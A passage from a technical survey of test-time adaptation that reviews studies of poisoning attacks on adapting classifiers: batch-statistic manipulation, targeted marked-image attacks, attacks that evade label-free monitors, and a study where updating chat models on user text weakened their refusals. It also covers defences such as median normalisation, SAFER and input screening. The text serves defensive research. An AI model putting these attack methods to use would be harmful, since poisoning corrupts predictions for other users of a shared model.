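CASTER's check rejected updates most often in the conditions where Tent helped most, with a correlation of −0.86. Khazem and Mohamed Serouis argue that no choice of limit would fix this. The check examines the frozen network's features, which Tent changes. A check for Tent would have to examine the network after the update, as AETTA and the risk monitor do.

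CASTER takes little compute for its own kind of update. It processed 1,076 images per second, compared with 667 for Tent and 1,194 for the frozen network, and matched Tent's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C for networks with batch normalisation. Khazem and Mohamed Serouis call their check a diagnostic and do not claim it is safe for arbitrary shifts.

### What a few labels buy

The impossibility results of Ben-David and colleagues apply only when there are no target labels. In the two-worlds example, one label is enough to tell whether the update helped, if it belongs to one of the 200 images on which the versions disagree.

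In less extreme cases, a few dozen labels can be enough. Suppose a radiologist labels a random 50 of the 200 images on which the two versions disagree, and the updated version is right on 35 of them. Then q is estimated at 0.7 and the gain at 0.2 · (2 · 0.7 − 1) = 8 points, plus or minus about 5, so the update almost certainly helped. If the radiologist drew the 50 images from the whole collection instead, only about ten would be disagreements. The margin would be about 12 points, which is too wide to tell a gain from a loss. Getting it down to 5 points would take about 290 labels.

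This comparison needs no more labels for a large network than for a small one, because it only checks which of two finished models is right more often. Training on labels is more demanding. *Active Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) proves that adding a small number of labelled test examples tightens the guaranteed limit on the error. But the theorem requires a sample at least on the scale of the VC dimension, a measure of how many examples a type of model can fit whatever their labels. For a large network this number is enormous, so the theorem offers little assurance to a hospital with 50 labels, although the labels may well help in practice.

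The yes-or-no answers that BiTTA trains on could also be used to check whether an update helped, but preferably not the same answers for both. A model trained on an answer tends to make predictions that fit it, so reusing that answer as a check makes the update look better than it is.

Labels also go out of date. Fifty labels from a foggy morning show whether an update helped in fog, but the same update may do harm by the afternoon. With a steady supply of labels, the false-alarm guarantee of Schirmer and colleagues' monitor no longer depends on the condition about flagged predictions. It requires only that the loss has fixed limits and that the inputs are independent. Consecutive frames from one camera are not independent.

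## Malicious inputs and the defences against them

A frozen classifier processes each image separately, so a malicious image can only cause a wrong answer for that image. When a model adapts to its users' inputs, one user's images can also change the answers that other users get. Researchers call it test-time poisoning when someone submits inputs designed to make the adapting model worse.

Malicious inputs can harm other users' predictions through shared batch statistics. Suppose a cloud service groups 200 images from different users into a batch, and one activation has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary images. An ordinary image with an activation of 2 keeps that value after normalisation. Now suppose an attacker supplies ten of the 200 images, each with an activation of 20. The batch mean rises to 1 and the standard deviation to about 4.5, so the ordinary image's activation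 of 2 becomes (2 − 1) / 4.5 = 0.22. The next layer receives a value about a tenth as large, even though the image and the weights have not changed.

In online adaptation, updates carry over, so a gradient step on an attacker's images can also harm later users, who get the changed weights. Ordinary mistakes make the weights drift too, but an attacker can choose the direction.

Methods such as MEMO, which adapt to one image and then reset, avoid both problems. Most methods instead use batches, carry updates over, or both, because this usually gives better accuracy.

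### An attacker who sees the whole batch

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, assumed an attacker who knows the model's current weights and can see the other users' images, as a malicious insider might. The attacker has no access to the training data and, in most of the tests, doesn't know which adaptation method the service uses. They control a few images in each batch of 200, and their main goal is to make the model assign a wrong label of their choosing to one particular image that they cannot alter.

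The table shows how often this worked on moderately corrupted images. The ranges cover six adaptation methods, including Tent and re-estimated statistics.

| Benchmark | 5% of the batch malicious | 10% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 23–26% | 46–55% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 26–47% | 72–94% |
| ImageNet-C | 93–99% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10-C, the attacker needed to control about a fifth of the batch to succeed in more than 80% of attempts. Wu and colleagues suspect that networks with more batch normalisation layers are easier to attack. With a fifth of the batch malicious, the attack succeeded 93% of the time on a network with 28 such layers and 79% of the time on one with 16.

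Re-estimating the statistics, which trains no parameters, was the most vulnerable method, so changing few or no parameters does not protect a model. Gradient steps lowered the attack's success rate somewhat, probably because the attack targeted only the statistics.

An attacker can also try to increase errors for all the other users. With 10% of the batch malicious, the error rate of a model using re-estimated statistics rose from 47.8% to 79.0% on the other users' ImageNet-C images. A less noticeable version on CIFAR-10-C, with 20% malicious images, still changed the chosen label in over 75% of attempts and lowered the other users' accuracy by only about 2 points. When Wu and colleagues allowed only changes that are almost invisible to people, the attack on ImageNet-C still succeeded nearly every time with 32 malicious images in the batch.

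### Attackers who can only submit inputs

An outside attacker would rarely see other customers' images or the current weights. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker who can submit inputs but sees neither the weights nor the model's answers. The attacker knows roughly what kind of data the model was trained on and wants to lower its accuracy in general.

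Ten malicious images cut accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83% in a model that used the rotation task of Sun and colleagues and adapted to one image at a time. Since different users never shared a batch, the damage must have come through updates carried over from earlier images, which the episodic version of the method would have discarded. When malicious images made up a tenth of a longer stream, accuracy fell by only 6.13 points.

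Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that both studies overstate the danger, because the attacker in the first can see other people's data and the attacker in the second submits all its images before any ordinary user arrives. Their own attacker tries to raise the error on other users' images while those users are using the service. It has the model's original, publicly available weights and sees the answers to its own inputs, but it doesn't know the current weights or the other users' images.

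Su and colleagues tested attacks spread evenly through the stream and attacks bunched together, and the bunched attacks generally did more harm. The table gives the error on ordinary users' images at the highest severity, without an attack and under the most damaging bunched attack.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, worst attack | ImageNet-C, no attack | ImageNet-C, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
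| No adaptation | 43.6% | 43.6% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Tent | 19.3% | 74.9% | 61.8% | 77.5% |
| EATA | 17.8% | 51.0% | not tested | not tested |
| SAR | 18.7% | 27.5% | 59.5% | 73.7% |
| CoTTA | 16.2% | 20.9% | 62.5% | 72.4% |
| ROID | 15.8% | 20.1% | 50.4% | 59.8% |

Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation methods are "more robust than previously believed". That is fair for CoTTA and ROID on CIFAR-10-C, both of which use slowly averaged weights. On ImageNet-C their error rose by nine to ten points, but every method was still better under attack than the unadapted network. The older attacks were also much weaker under the new rules. The one from Wu and colleagues, for instance, raised Tent's error on CIFAR-10-C to only 22.8%. But the worst attack left Tent, one of the most widely used methods, 31 points worse than the unadapted network on CIFAR-10-C.

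### An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed

An attack that ruins accuracy for everyone is likely to be noticed. *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) studies an attacker who wants the model to give a chosen label to every image that carries a certain mark, such as a small pattern on an object in front of a camera, and to treat all other images as usual. The attacker has the model's original weights but doesn't see other users' images or know which adaptation method is running. In the main tests, the attacker controls half of every batch.

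The attack succeeded on about 90% of the marked images, ranging from 67% to 97% across five adaptation methods, three benchmarks and two kinds of mark. The overall mix of predicted classes hardly changed, so an operator looking for a sudden excess of one class would have seen nothing unusual. On CIFAR-10-C, the mix differed from the mix without an attack by 0.006 on a standard measure, compared with over 0.03 for an earlier attack.

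Other label-free statistics changed more. Nguyen and Nguyen measured how far the attack shifted the entropies of ordinary predictions and how much it changed the agreement between an image and an altered copy. On CIFAR-10-C, the change in agreement was 21, compared with 28 for the earlier, less successful attack. Their comparison doesn't include how much either measure varies between two runs without an attack, so it is hard to say whether an operator would have noticed the attack.

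Half the batch is also a large share for one attacker to control. The attack's success rate fell to about 60% when the attacker's share varied at random between 10% and 50%, and to about 38% when it was mostly close to 10%. A large public service would be much harder to attack this way than one with few users.

The label-free checks from the previous section seem poorly suited to detecting such an attack. The monitor of Schirmer and colleagues, for example, tracks the average error over the stream, and a few wrong answers on marked images barely change it. A small set of labels would help only if it included some marked images. None of the attack studies described here tested these checks.

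### Making the batch statistics harder to move

An attacker cannot change the training-time mean and variance, so Wu and colleagues mixed them with those of the batch, giving the training statistics a weight τ. Schneider and colleagues had done the same for small batches. In the example with ten malicious images, τ = 0.6 gives a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 2.9, so the ordinary user's activation of 2 becomes 0.55 instead of 0.22, which is less distorted but still far from 2.

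A higher τ also corrects less of the real shift. On ImageNet-C, accuracy began to fall only when τ exceeded 0.6. With τ at 0.6 and a robustly trained main network, an attacker who controlled 10% of the batch succeeded about 20% of the time. The malicious images disturbed the later layers most, so Wu and colleagues also tried using only the training statistics in the last few normalisation layers. Doing this in eight layers of an ordinary network cut the attack's success rate by about 40 percentage points and lowered accuracy by at most about 2 points. They don't consider the problem solved, since an attacker who controls more images can still succeed.

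Robust training means training the main network on maliciously altered images as well as ordinary ones. On ImageNet-C it cut the attack's success rate by about 80 percentage points when the attacker controlled 8 of the 200 images in a batch, but with 32 the attacker again succeeded more than 70% of the time. Cong and colleagues tested robust training and three other defences, including reducing the number of colours in each image, against their own attack and found none effective.

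The effect of robust training on accuracy when there is no attack depends on the task. Wu and colleagues found that robustly trained networks with re-estimated statistics were at least as accurate as standard ones on ordinary ImageNet-C images. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) reports that a robustly trained network without adaptation scored 58.1% on unaltered PACS images, against 80.1% for a standard one. In fully test-time adaptation, the operator has only a finished model and may not be able to retrain it.

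### Medians in place of means

*MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the batch mean with the median. If ten of 200 activations are 20 and the rest are 0, the mean is 1 and the median is 0. If the ten values were 2,000 instead, the mean would be 100 and the median would still be 0.

Park and colleagues prove that this holds in general. A single malicious value can move a mean as far as the attacker likes, but the median is guaranteed to stay within the range of the ordinary values until the attacker controls half of all the values.

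The proof covers only the centre of the distribution. MedBN still computes the spread as the average squared distance from the median, and extreme values can inflate this average as before. In the earlier example, with ordinary values spread around 0, MedBN turns the ordinary user's activation of 2 into 0.42. That is better than 0.22, but most of the distortion comes from the inflated spread. Park and colleagues also tried using a median for the spread, which gave a strong defence but lowered accuracy substantially, so they kept the average.

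MedBN is easy to add because it needs no training and works with any method that re-estimates these statistics. Park and colleagues report that it beat the other defences they compared under every attack they tried, including some by attackers who knew about MedBN. When Koziak and Guo added it to Tent, accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 1.5 percentage points on PACS and 2.7 on OfficeHome.

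MedBN helped much less against the attack by Nguyen and Nguyen, which still succeeded about 80% of the time. That attacker controlled exactly half the batch, just beyond what the theorem covers, so the test is weak evidence of how MedBN would perform against an attacker who controls 5% of it.

### Averaging over altered copies

SAFER, the method of Koziak and Guo, is a layer that goes around an existing adaptation method such as Tent. It relies on the fact that malicious changes to an image are usually fine patterns, which blurring weakens. For each batch:

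1. It makes four altered copies of every image. Each copy goes through at least one operation that removes fine detail, such as a blur.
2. It runs the originals and the copies through the network and measures how well the features of each version agree with those of the others.
3. It drops the version that agrees least, often the original when the images are malicious, and averages the predictions of the rest, giving more weight to those that agree more.
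4. It passes this average to Tent, which takes its usual gradient step.

The attacker in these tests doesn't know the deployed weights, but has labelled data similar to the target data. It alters some or all of the images in the stream so that the model misclassifies them. The score includes the altered images, whereas the earlier studies measured harm to other users. A frozen network also gets altered images wrong, as the first row shows. All figures are averages over the four styles in PACS.

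| What runs | No images altered | Half altered | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, no adaptation | 80.1% | 58.6% | 37.6% |
| Robustly trained network, no adaptation | 58.1% | 58.0% | 57.8% |
| Tent | 85.3% | 53.1% | 27.8% |
| Tent with MedBN | 83.8% | 52.9% | 25.0% |
| Tent with JPEG compression | 84.6% | 80.1% | 75.8% |
| Tent with a plain average over the copies | 84.3% | 80.4% | 76.8% |
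| Tent with SAFER | 84.5% | 80.8% | 79.8% |

Adaptation gained five points on ordinary images but lost five or more when half the images were malicious. MedBN made no real difference, which is unsurprising because a steadier batch centre does not help with an image that is itself altered.

SAFER worked very well, but it lowered accuracy by less than a point on PACS and almost four points on OfficeHome. It also takes about five times the compute because it processes five versions of each image. Saving each image as a JPEG file, which discards fine detail, gives most of the benefit with much less compute. Its accuracy was within a point of SAFER's when half the images were malicious and within four points when all of them were.

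These results depend on the attacker not knowing about the defence. Koziak and Guo also tested an attacker who designs images specifically to defeat SAFER. On the paintings, SAFER's accuracy fell from 80–84% to 13–18%, and to 6–7% when the attacker put in more effort. The plain average failed in the same way, so the weakness comes from relying on random alterations, however the method weights them. Anyone who publishes which defence a service uses should expect this kind of attack.

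### Separate users and regular resets

The most direct protection is to adapt a separate copy of the model for each user, so that an attacker's images change only the attacker's copy. The service also has to keep users' images in separate batches, because images in the same batch can share statistics, which would let an attacker affect other users' predictions.

Adapting separately for each user lowers accuracy because each user supplies fewer images, and many methods do much worse with small batches. If the adapted part is as small as one of ReservoirTTA's saved states, storing it for 10,000 users would take only 1.5 gigabytes.

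Separation also fails if the service later merges what the copies have learned. In federated learning, many devices each update their own copy of a model, and a server combines the updates into a new shared version. *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who controls one or a few of these devices, sees only the shared model, and takes part only in some rounds. The attacker's updates spread through the shared model and lowered accuracy on the honest devices as well.

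Resets limit how long a harmful update lasts, but they can't protect users in the same batch as the attacker. Re-estimated statistics are in effect reset after every batch, yet they were the easiest target for Wu and colleagues. A reset every 64,000 images, as in RDumb, would also leave plenty of time for an attack that needs ten. None of the studies described here tested regular full resets against an attacker.

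There is more evidence for gentler ways of limiting updates. Su and colleagues name four practices that seem to help: leaving out uncertain predictions, training on altered copies, averaging the weights over time, and restoring randomly chosen weights to their original values. CoTTA uses the last three, and its error on CIFAR-10-C rose by less than five points under the worst of the bunched attacks, compared with 56 points for Tent. It also cut the success rate of Nguyen and Nguyen's attack to about 13%, but a simple change to the malicious images, not tailored to CoTTA, raised the rate back to 41%.

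### Screening inputs before the model learns from them

EATA, SAR and other methods already leave out images with uncertain predictions, but this mostly fails to screen out malicious ones. When Park and colleagues made 20% of each batch malicious and applied two such filters, at least 15% of the remaining images were malicious. In tests by Nguyen and Nguyen, the malicious images had lower entropy than the ordinary ones, so a filter for uncertainty would favour them.

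These filters also act too late to protect the batch statistics, because they need the network's prediction to decide whether to skip an image. By then the image has already affected the mean and variance used to normalise other users' images, so images have to be screened before they enter the batch.

Nguyen and Nguyen also tested a defence that looks for a suspicious mark in an image and removes it. It lowered the attack's success rate from 79–93% to 51–66%.

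Screening has looked more promising for text. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) found with four openly available models that updating a chat model on its user's text can weaken its refusals. Each conversation already had its own low-rank adapter, which the service deleted at the end, but this separation didn't help because the attacker was the user. A separate model that screened the messages flagged every attack before the final request. A monitor based on perplexity, the signal that drives the updates, missed every successful attack on the one model where they tried it.

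Screening may be easier here because harmful intent is often visible in the text, while a malicious image can look like any other photo. A perfect score is likely to fall once attackers write messages to get past the screen, as SAFER's score did when attackers adapted to it.

### What applies to small auxiliary networks

The image studies mostly attacked methods that adjust the main network's normalisation layers. Among the studies described here, only Feng and colleagues attacked a small module attached to a frozen network. Cong and colleagues used the rotation task to attack a model with a small extra branch, but that model's updates also change the main network's shared layers. None of these studies tested the image modules, side networks or controllers from the earlier sections, so what follows is inferred from how those methods work.

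EcoTTA's modules contain batch normalisation layers and carry their updates forward, so malicious images could harm predictions for both other images in the same batch and later ones. Its penalty for moving away from the frozen network's outputs might limit the damage, which would be worth testing. TinyTTA uses no batch statistics and processes one image at a time, so images can't directly interfere with one another. However, its exits keep their updates, so malicious images could still affect later ones.

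When the small network runs beside a frozen main network, the frozen network still contributes to every answer, but this may not be enough to stop an attack. In SAIL, a confidently wrong small network can overturn a correct answer from CLIP, so an attacker would only have to corrupt the small network. TAST discards only the least confident entries from its store of features, so confidently misclassified malicious images could stay there for a long time.

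Controllers such as RNA compute a fresh adjustment each time, so they are the least exposed to attacks from other users, at least when they process one image at a time. However, someone could still cause a wrong adjustment by supplying false clicks or depth measurements as the signal. Yeo and colleagues trained RNA to cope with random noise in the depths, which is a milder problem than deliberate errors. L2C adapts to each camera only once, from 16 photos, so whoever controls those photos could affect all later predictions for that camera.

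Lee and colleagues showed that BiTTA tolerates some randomly wrong answers from users, but it uses only three answers per batch, so one user who lies on purpose could supply all of them.

If the main network is frozen, the operator can also run it with its stored statistics, so that no other user's input can affect its answer, and compare that answer with the adapted one. A person could review important cases where the two differ, such as a scan that only the adapted model classifies as healthy. Adaptation changes many answers for good reasons, so there could be many cases to review in heavy fog or after a change of scanner.
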